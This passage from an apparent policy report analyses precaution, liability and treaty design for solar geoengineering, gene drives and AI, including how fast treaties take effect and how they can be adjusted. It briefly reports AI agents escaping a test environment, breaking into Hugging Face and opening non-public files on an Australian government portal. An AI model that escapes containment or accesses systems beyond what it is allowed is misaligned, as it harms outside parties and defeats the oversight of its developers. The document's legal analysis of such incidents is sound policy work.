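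It could, however, show whether the particles clump together, and even a much smaller test might do that. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) proposes judging field experiments by their scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. A harmless test of a narrow question might meet these criteria. The Amsterdam argument is therefore strong against the claim that experiments will prove deployment safe, but weaker as a reason to forbid every experiment.

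*Precaution Means Non-Use: A Response to UNEP's Working Paper* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues, 2026) gives the legal argument in more detail. It responds to the UN Environment Programme, which had found in May that solar geoengineering was not a viable climate response but had still favoured more research. It relies on three advisory opinions. In 2024 the law of the sea tribunal held that states breach due diligence if they disregard serious risks to the marine environment. The ICJ's climate opinion treated precaution as a guiding principle. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went furthest in 2025 by reversing the burden of proof in environmental matters, which means that whoever wants to use a technology must show that it is safe.

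The argument depends heavily on that reversal, which is also its least settled part. Argentina sought the same reversal in *Pulp Mills*, and the ICJ replied that precaution might help to interpret the river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. The Inter-American Court's opinion is addressed to states in the Americas, and the United States has never accepted that court's jurisdiction. None of the three opinions was about geoengineering. The existing duty to take serious risks into account is well established, but whether it requires non-use is still a matter of argument. Some of those who argue that it does, including Aarti Gupta, have also campaigned for the Non-Use Agreement.

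Their opponents point out that warming is also a serious and partly irreversible danger. The UN climate convention calls for precautionary measures both to limit the causes of climate change and to "mitigate its adverse effects". Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, examine EU law and find precautionary arguments on both sides. They conclude that the principle requires a comprehensive review of the science before a decision, and then leaves governments wide discretion. Someone who thinks precaution forbids geoengineering therefore needs another premise, such as a moral objection to interfering with nature.

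Jonathan Wiener and colleagues want analysts to compare all the risks of each climate policy. Duncan McLaren objects that such comparisons tend to compare well-run geoengineering with badly run emission cuts. He also objects that they imply a choice between geoengineering and unchecked warming, when governments could still transform their energy systems.

Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues also reject trading one risk against another. Yet they describe precaution as a scientific assessment followed by a weighing of "the costs and benefits of action and inaction", and warming is one possible cost of inaction. Their best reply is that governments can cut emissions without starting a second intervention. This is persuasive for governments planning now, but less so for a government already facing severe warming. According to the IPCC findings in the ICJ's opinion, even deep and rapid cuts would take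 around two decades to slow warming noticeably. A government in that position would also lack any research that a ban had blocked, as Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argue.

The rule against harm would still apply even if the overall balance of risks favored solar geoengineering. POST reports that some forms of it might reduce climate risk globally but increase it in some regions. A state owes the duty of prevention to each country it might injure, so a benefit to most of the world would not by itself defeat a claim from a country that suffered drought as a result.

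### Stopping, recalling and switching off

How much evidence a cautious government should demand beforehand depends partly on whether anyone could reverse a mistake.

| | If the operator stops | What others could do | When reversal becomes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol injection | The particles fall out, and the masked warming returns | Restart the flights within months | Gradually, as the masked warming grows |
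| Self-sustaining gene drive | It keeps spreading | Release a corrective drive, which nobody has tested in the wild | At release |
| Published model weights | The copies keep working | Strengthen defences or restrict large-scale computing | At publication |
| Hosted model | Access ends | Little more, unless someone has stolen the weights | At theft, or when an agent does lasting damage |

Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, use the term "termination shock" for the rebound in warming after solar geoengineering stops. Its size depends on how much warming the particles were masking. The Earth now warms by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so ending a programme that masked 0.2 degrees would bring back less than a decade's worth of warming. Ending one that masked 2 degrees would bring back about eighty years' worth within a decade or two.

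Operators would have several months to restart the flights before the shock began. Tang and Kemp worry about disasters that would prevent this, such as a solar storm that disabled electronics and navigation across much of the world. They also doubt that governments would end the programme in an orderly way, because industries and infrastructure would grow up around it. Young (2023), in *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, notes that a state which blamed the programme for its droughts might deliberately disrupt it, but she accepts that worsening climate change could be more dangerous than the particles.

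Stopping achieves nothing once a gene drive has been released or a model's weights have been published. A corrective drive might overwrite the harmful change, but it would leave its own engineered DNA in the population. Published weights may become less dangerous as software makers fix the flaws the model can find. The model's help with making a biological weapon would stay dangerous for much longer, because vaccines and hospitals improve more slowly than software.

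Hosting a model or releasing a few kilograms of aerosol leaves more opportunity to learn from the results and stop, so a cautious government could accept less proof of safety beforehand.

### What precaution would mean for AI

Applied to AI, the Amsterdam reading would forbid a frontier system until its developer had shown that the risks were acceptable. But the case for non-use also depends on the claim that nobody can gather this evidence safely, which is not true for most current models. Developers can test a hosted model on a closed network and then release it to a small group. The claim becomes more plausible as models become more capable. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment before they broke into Hugging Face, so the testing itself harmed an outsider. If nobody could contain a system during its tests, the argument against geoengineering would apply to it almost unchanged.

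The weighing approach also counts what people lose by waiting. Delaying a model may delay a medical discovery, and patients who die in the meantime never benefit from it. Suppose a year's use of a model is worth *B*, a disaster would cause a loss of *L*, and a year of testing would lower the probability of disaster from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>. Waiting is worthwhile if (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*L* is greater than *B*. If the loss would be a thousand times the yearly benefit, testing only has to lower the probability of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

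If the developer would learn nothing from the tests, however, the year is wasted, and the choice is between releasing the model and never releasing it. The calculation also assumes that no rival releases a similar model in the meantime. Davies and Vinders's procedural approach would require a government to review what is known about these quantities before deciding, but would still let it decide either way.

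### Harm without physical damage

Environmental law may not cover most of the harm people fear from AI. The International Law Commission limited its 2001 draft to harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences", mainly to leave out the effects of economic policy. Its commentary adds that the harm must follow from the activity's physical nature, so the draft covers the risk of an accidental explosion at a weapons store but not the later use of the weapons in a war. By the same logic, the draft would apply to a data centre that polluted a shared river, but hardly to criminals who used a model to shut down a foreign hospital. An agent that opened the gates of a dam would be a borderline case, because the flood is physical but the activity that caused it is computation.

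The Commission's limit applied only to its own draft, and customary law may be wider. In *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021), Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argue that a patchwork of existing duties, including the one in *Corfu Channel*, already requires states to prevent harm through computer networks. Several governments have taken a similar view, but the United States told a UN group of experts in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence is a general legal obligation. UN members have endorsed a norm that states should not knowingly allow wrongful computer operations from their territory, but that norm is voluntary. A claim over AI would depend on the due diligence duty, which the United States, home to most leading developers, contests.

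Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025) that states build agents that obey instructions but refuse to break a designated treaty. This could help when a government deploys the agent, because the government is already responsible for what its officials do with their tools. The proposal does not settle what a government owes when a private company's agent does something nobody ordered.

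### The Australian portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government data portal. A claim by Australia against the United States over the incident would have to overcome several obstacles.

Australia would first need to show a legally relevant harm. If the agent only read the files, it did no physical damage, so the environmental rule helps little. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial restatement by a group of experts, applies due diligence to cyber operations with "serious adverse consequences" for another state. Exposing defence secrets or thousands of personal records might meet that threshold, but opening a few routine files probably would not. Australia could instead claim that the intrusion itself breached its sovereignty, but states disagree about whether this is enough. The African Union said in 2024 that any unauthorised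 access by one state to computers in another is unlawful, while Britain has denied since 2018 that current law contains a specific rule of this kind. International law does not clearly forbid peacetime spying either, so Australia's claim would be uncertain even if an American intelligence agency had opened the same files on purpose.

The law is more settled on who was responsible for the intrusion. A state is responsible for its officials, for bodies that exercise governmental authority, and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. OpenAI is a private company, and a state does not become responsible for a company's acts by licensing it, regulating it or buying from it. Unless American officials directed the agent, the intrusion was not an act of the United States. The agent's autonomy does not change this, because a company does not become part of the state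 when its software acts unexpectedly.

Australia would therefore have to rely on what the United States failed to do. In the American view, general international law imposed no duty of diligence. If such a duty did exist, it would have required reasonable measures against a foreseeable risk. American law already punished deliberate hacking, including of some foreign computers, but a crime that requires intent is hard to apply to an intrusion that nobody planned. Australia could argue that the country with the leading developers should also have required them to contain their agents during tests. The United States could answer that it had no specific warning in June. That answer is much weaker for the period after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. If American officials learned of the Australian intrusion before Australia did, *Corfu Channel* would support an argument that they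 should have warned Australia.

If Australia proved all this, international law would require the United States to stop the breach and repair the injury. For files that an agent merely read, the repair might be an apology or a declaration like the one Argentina received. Australia could also claim its provable costs, but courts can award much less than a state claims. Costa Rica sought about $6.7 million for damage from channels Nicaragua dug on its territory, and in 2018 the ICJ awarded it about $379,000. Australia would also struggle to bring the case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, so Australia would need American consent or a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction over the dispute.

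Australia has more direct options against the company. It can investigate under its own criminal law, although the offence of unauthorised access requires intention and knowledge, which again fits a human hacker better than a company that did not intend its agent to gain access. Both countries belong to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, so Australian police could ask for American help obtaining records. The Australian government could also buy AI services only from developers that contain their agents during tests and report intrusions promptly. It would not have to show that the United States had broken any rule.

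## Can treaties keep pace, and do the leading states join?

The law on cross-border harm gives a state in Australia's position so little to rely on that firmer duties would need a new agreement. Skeptics of such an agreement usually object that treaties take so long to bind anyone that the technology has moved on by then, and that the states with the most activity to restrain don't join.

### How long treaties take

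The two biosafety protocols and the London Protocol's amendment on marine geoengineering were slow at every stage. Treaties on ozone and nuclear accidents, included for comparison, were much faster. The length of talks is measured from the first session of the group that drafted the text. For the marine amendment, it is measured from the meeting at which the parties agreed to consider a binding rule.

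| Agreement | Talks began | Adopted | In force | Ratifications needed | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol | July 1996 | January 2000 | September 2003 | 50 | About 173 parties |
| Its liability protocol | May 2005 | October 2010 | March 2018 | 40 | More than 50 parties |
| London Protocol amendment | October 2008 | October 2013 | Not in force | Two-thirds of parties, about 36 | 6 acceptances by early 2024 |
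| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 11, with two-thirds of world consumption | Every UN member |
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 3 | About 130 parties |

The Cartagena Protocol took a little over seven years from its first session to enter into force, and its liability protocol took nearly thirteen. The marine amendment is still not in force after eighteen years. It gained six acceptances in its first ten years, and at that rate the thirty it still needs would take about fifty more years.

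AI capabilities may advance a great deal before a treaty takes effect. METR, an American research group, estimates the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a similar figure for a stricter version that requires 80% success. The Cartagena Protocol entered into force 43 months after its adoption. If the trend held for that long and states adopted a treaty when models could manage one-hour tasks, models could manage tasks of about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year, by the time the treaty took effect.

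This is a strong argument against fixing a list of worrying abilities in the body of a treaty, but a weaker one against treaties in general, since a rule about purposes can outlast many generations of technology, as the ban on biological weapons has. The working-year figure is also an illustration rather than a forecast, because METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear measure of success, and METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

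Treaties also vary in how fast they take effect. Governments began drafting the nuclear notification convention three months after the Chernobyl accident, and it was in force three months later. It needed only three ratifications and required little more of states than prompt notice of accidents that might affect others. No disaster prompted the marine amendment, and there was almost no industry for it to regulate, so few parliaments had a reason to hurry. An AI treaty negotiated after a serious accident might take effect much faster than the biosafety protocols did, although it would probably also require less of states.

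### Softer rules from the CBD

Between 2000 and 2010 the parties to the CBD concluded two binding treaties, the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety and the Nagoya Protocol on benefit-sharing, and the parties to the Cartagena Protocol added a third, on liability. Neither group has concluded a binding treaty on biotechnology since. In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and colleagues proposed three measures of how far states have turned an issue over to law: whether the rules are binding, how precise they are, and whether states let a third party interpret or apply them. The parties' 2022 and 2024 decisions on three long-running subjects score low on all three measures.

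The parties created the Cali Fund for genetic sequence data, but they only "invited" governments to encourage companies to pay, and they described the payment rates as indicative. In 2018 they set up a process for choosing which subjects needed new guidance on the risks of living modified organisms. In 2022 they declined to write guidance on modified fish, which can swim across borders and breed with wild populations. By 2024 the process had produced voluntary guidance on one subject, gene drives in mosquitoes. The parties "welcomed" that guidance but did not adopt it.

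The Cartagena Protocol's compliance committee also asked the parties to consider their conflicting interpretations of "living modified organism", which leave the status of many genome-edited plants unclear. EU countries and the large crop exporters disagreed so sharply that the 2024 meeting only encouraged governments to submit information about their own laws. Synthetic biology, the third subject, had the longest decline.

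The most likely explanation is a change in who gains from biotechnology. In the 1990s most developing countries had no biotechnology industry and feared being sold foreign products, while the EU wanted international rules that matched its own strict ones. Together they had more influence than the exporting countries. Since then Brazil has become one of the largest growers of genetically modified crops, China and India have built substantial biotechnology industries, and the African Union has taken an interest in genome editing for farming. The EU has moved to exempt many gene-edited plants from its own law, and environmental campaigners have largely turned to climate change.

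A more hopeful reading is that non-binding decisions prepare the way for binding ones. The Nagoya Protocol followed eight years after a set of voluntary guidelines. The same could still happen with sequence data, where the parties have at least agreed to keep working, but it seems unlikely in synthetic biology, where they cut back the work they had begun. Three subjects at two conferences are also too few to show that states have lost the ability to write binding law on biotechnology. Some of the law-making has moved elsewhere, as in the 2023 treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, which has been in force since January 2026 and contains binding rules on sharing the benefits of marine genetic resources and of the data taken from them.

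### Synthetic biology, 2010 to 2026

In May 2010 the American geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterium that ran on a genome his team had synthesised. That October, at the Nagoya meeting where they also adopted the geoengineering decision, the CBD's parties urged governments to apply precaution before releasing synthetic life, cells or genomes into the environment. In 2012 they noted a need to consider the possible effects of synthetic biology, and in 2014 they set up an expert group.

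Four years later the parties agreed that "broad and regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessing" was needed, according to CBD's *Synthetic biology*. Horizon scanning means looking systematically for developments that are not yet in use but may call for rules. They started such a process only in December 2022 and set up a multidisciplinary expert group to support it until the next conference.

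According to Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *COP16*, the group chose five topics: the use of AI in synthetic biology, gene drives against disease carriers and invasive species, insects engineered to limit their own numbers, vaccines that spread by themselves through wildlife, and the small part that developing countries play in the field. The experts recommended deeper assessments of the topics they thought called for precaution.

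At COP16 in Cali in 2024, the parties dropped those recommendations. Sirinathsinghji and Lim, who write for the Third World Network, a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, report that countries with biotechnology interests tried to end the scanning process, and that some wanted any future work to cover only benefits. The compromise set up a smaller expert group, which would still assess both good and bad effects, and ordered an action plan on training, technology transfer and shared knowledge, but it did not expressly continue the scanning process. The parties had taken twelve years to move from a first call for precaution to a working process for spotting new developments, and they scaled that process back after two years.

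The exporters were only partly right in arguing that the Cartagena Protocol already covers the risks. It covers those of a particular organism being sent to a particular country. An assessor under the protocol examines the organism in the application and has no reason to consider what laboratories will be able to make in five years. The protocol also doesn't cover a computer program that designs genomes, because the program is not an organism. In September 2025, less than a year after the Cali conference, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. Although these viruses cannot infect people, they are a fair example of the developments a scanning process is meant to identify.

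Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) supports the new course, arguing that countries need the capacity to research and develop these technologies more than they need further assessments or scanning exercises. The network represents people who want gene drive research to go ahead, so its preference is unsurprising, but a ministry with two biologists can do little with a long report on self-spreading vaccines. That ministry also needs people who can evaluate the technologies it is offered, and the two sides have disagreed mainly over whether training should cover this skill.

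The new expert group met in Montreal in May 2026 and reported that it was still unclear which applications counted as synthetic biology under the definition the parties had used since 2016, which made recent developments hard to analyse (CBD, 2026). The CBD's scientific advisory body discussed the subject in Nairobi that summer. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) describes intense debate all week, partly because a few rich countries and companies hold most of the research and patents.

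The advisory body sent the conference a draft with many square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Even the opening verb of the first paragraph was unsettled, and appears in CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026) as "[Adopts][Takes note". The Third World Network (2026) reported that delegates had left the major differences for Yerevan. COP17 adopted a decision on synthetic biology there in October, and the CBD secretariat's closing statement lists it among the scientific decisions without describing its terms. Such a decision is not binding, whichever verb the parties chose.

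### Who stays outside

The United States helped write the CBD's rules on biotechnology but is not bound by them. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved the convention by 16 votes to 3 in 1994, but the full Senate never voted. Ratification takes two-thirds of the senators present, so just over a third of them can keep the country out of a treaty that the president wants. American delegates can attend and speak at CBD meetings as observers, and in the Cartagena talks they worked through the Miami Group of crop exporters.

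Of that group, Canada, Argentina and Australia have also stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol, while Uruguay joined in 2011. According to the industry-backed organisation ISAAA, the United States, Argentina and Canada planted about 108 million of the world's 190 million hectares of modified crops in 2019. More than half of the crop area the protocol might concern was therefore in countries that have never joined it.

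The Cartagena Protocol has survived without US ratification because importing countries do most of the enforcement. A grower in Iowa who wants to sell seed to a party must satisfy that party's law, even though the United States has not ratified the protocol. Joining can also be a better way to hold rules back than staying out. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they decide by consensus, and a single persistent member can stop a text. Brazil joined the protocol in 2003 and now seems to prefer that the CBD leave biotechnology alone, a position it can argue for as a member.

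The states that matter for AI have quite different records.

| | CBD | Cartagena Protocol | London Protocol | Montreal Protocol | Council of Europe AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed only | Outside | Signed only | Party | Signed only |
| China | Party | Party | Party | Party | Outside |
| European Union | Party | Party | Left to member states | Party | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | Party | Party | Party | Party | Signed only |
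| Canada | Party | Signed only | Party | Party | Signed only |

China looks much more willing to join than the United States. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and a few months later the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel. But China joined the Cartagena Protocol as a large importer of soybeans, so the protocol gave it a right to refuse other countries' products and required rather little of its own companies. China is a leading developer of AI, so its record as an importer is weak evidence of whether it would accept binding limits on AI.

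Ozone is the better test, since both powers gave something up. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compiled American government estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. By those estimates, the United States would have gained even if it alone had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals. China did not join until 1991, a year after the richer members had agreed to a fund that would pay developing countries' costs. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply. In AI, the closest inducement would be the access to advanced chips that Belfield's plan would offer.

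### Two failures at the Environment Assembly

The UN Environment Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, normally meets every two years and usually decides by consensus. In March 2019, Switzerland and about ten other countries asked it to commission an assessment of solar geoengineering and of methods for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal, and Switzerland withdrew it.

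Switzerland tried again in 2024 with a more modest request for an expert group on the risks and opportunities of solar geoengineering. This time the main obstacle was opposition from countries that wanted tighter restrictions. African environment ministers had called in 2023 for an international mechanism to ensure that nobody used the technology, and a group led by African countries proposed a ban (Sikorsky and Ellison, 2025, *Managing the Security Risks of Geoengineering*). Neither proposal succeeded, and the December 2025 session produced no resolution on the subject either.

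Governments that wanted fewer limits helped to stop the first attempt. The second failed partly because of a dispute with governments that wanted many more limits. People who think a technology should never be used have a reason to object even to an expert group if it would discuss the technology's opportunities. A similar dispute could arise over AI if some governments treated a licensing treaty as permission to build systems that others wanted to prohibit.

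Although the resolution to order a study was blocked, the UN Environment Programme, which answers to the Assembly, published its own expert review of solar geoengineering in 2023. Officials with a budget and a general mandate can sometimes do preparatory work that their member states cannot agree to order, but they cannot make its conclusions binding.

### Treaties that can change

Negotiators have long known that technical rules go out of date, and many treaties contain quicker ways to revise them. These procedures differ in what they can change and whether they can bind a state against its will.

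| Procedure | What it can change | Agreement needed | When the change binds | Can a member opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD decision | Guidance | Consensus | Usually never | No need |
| London Protocol, change to an annex | Lists and technical criteria | Two-thirds of those voting | After 100 days | Yes, within the 100 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, change to an annex | Lists of chemicals | No objection, or a vote of the members | 180 days after notice of approval | No |
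| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Cuts in chemicals already listed | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds, with majorities of rich and poor members | Six months after notice | No |
| Montreal Protocol, amendment | New chemicals and new duties | Two-thirds, then ratification | Only for states that ratify | Yes, by not ratifying |

A COP decision is the easiest to obtain and has the least effect, but it still requires the members to meet. Carbon Brief reports that COP16 overran so badly that it lost its quorum, the number of members that must be present to decide, and had to resume in Rome months later. COP17 finished its main business, but the next conference is two years later, in 2028. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times in those two years.

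Annexes are a better answer, as the London Protocol shows. In November 2006 its parties changed an annex so that companies could store carbon dioxide under the seabed, and the change took effect 100 days later, in February 2007. The geoengineering amendment is stuck because it adds a new article, which needs ratification. If it ever enters into force, the parties could add further techniques to its list by the 100-day route, so they would face the long wait only once. In 2022 they began to examine four candidates, including spraying sea salt to brighten clouds.

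The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for updating its lists of chemicals, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors may check. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty's general ban already covered the weapon, but its lists did not include the Novichok family. In November 2019, the members, including Russia, agreed to add these agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Although the procedure had been available since the treaty began in 1997, this was the first change to the lists, and it took an attack to prompt it.

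The Montreal Protocol's adjustments go furthest, because they bind every party, including any that voted against them. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed that to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. None of these changes required new ratification. The parties have reached all their adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made it harder to hold out.

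The procedure also depends on other conditions. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years, so the parties argue from the same facts. The parties adjust quantities, in tonnes, of chemicals the treaty already names. Substitutes were becoming available as the cuts deepened. The procedure cannot add new chemicals to the treaty, so the parties needed a full amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, which the United States did not ratify until 2022.

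An AI treaty could put its compute threshold in an annex and let the parties adjust it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls three- to sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4 during a six-month notice period, which negotiators could allow for by setting the threshold somewhat low. They could also schedule cuts in advance, as the Montreal Protocol does. For example, the threshold could fall every January unless the parties voted to keep it. Stalling would then let the threshold keep falling, whereas under a fixed threshold it helps governments that want the rule to weaken.

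Persuading the leading states to accept an adjustment procedure would be harder, because they would be consenting in advance to rules they had not yet seen. Courts in the United States have been wary of this. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that certain decisions the Montreal Protocol's parties made after the United States had ratified it were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. That case concerned exemptions for a pesticide, not a formal adjustment, but it would certainly come up if the Senate were asked to let other countries vote on limits for American AI companies. An opt-out like the London Protocol's would calm such fears, but it would also let the United States or China leave any rule that began to hurt them.

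### Trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol also gave outsiders a reason to join. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Later they also banned exports of the chemicals to those countries and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were complying anyway were exempt. South Korea, which exported appliances and electronics worldwide, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade rules.

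The parties had planned to consider also banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a chlorofluorocarbon solvent. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible, because nobody could tell from a finished board how a factory had cleaned it. Trager and colleagues' import ban would face the same problem on a far larger scale, so the ozone precedent favours narrower restrictions on chips and AI services.

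Trade measures also need the support of a sufficiently large group of states from the day they take effect. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled had ratified it. This prevented it from taking effect with only minor consumers as members. An AI treaty could use a similar test based on advanced chips or computing capacity. On any plausible figures, it could then not enter into force until the United States, and perhaps China, had ratified it.

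### Starting with a few states

Sikorsky and Ellison doubt that a global treaty on geoengineering would come soon enough to influence research. They count thirteen years from the first UN study of the ozone problem to the signing of the Montreal Protocol, even though that problem was much simpler and a united group of powerful countries backed the treaty. They suggest that the United States seek agreement with a few key powers alongside the wider talks, starting with Britain and the EU. The three would then decide together how to approach China.

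This order makes sense for geoengineering because much of the research takes place in the United States and Britain, whose governments could set conditions on it immediately. For AI, it has the same weakness as Belfield's plan to start with American allies, because it leaves the partner that is hardest to recruit until last.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a more useful precedent, because the rivals wrote it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued for almost five years over a ban on all nuclear tests, and could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests, which a country might be able to hide, and agreed to ban the rest after eleven days of talks in Moscow. The treaty was in force by October. More than a hundred other states, which had no part in the drafting, signed it before the end of the year.

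The 1963 treaty was agreed quickly because it left out anything that needed inspectors, but this was also its major weakness. The three powers moved their tests underground and continued the arms race. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. A few leading states can evidently agree within weeks when they want to, but in 1963 they banned only tests that each could monitor from outside the others' territory and could do without.
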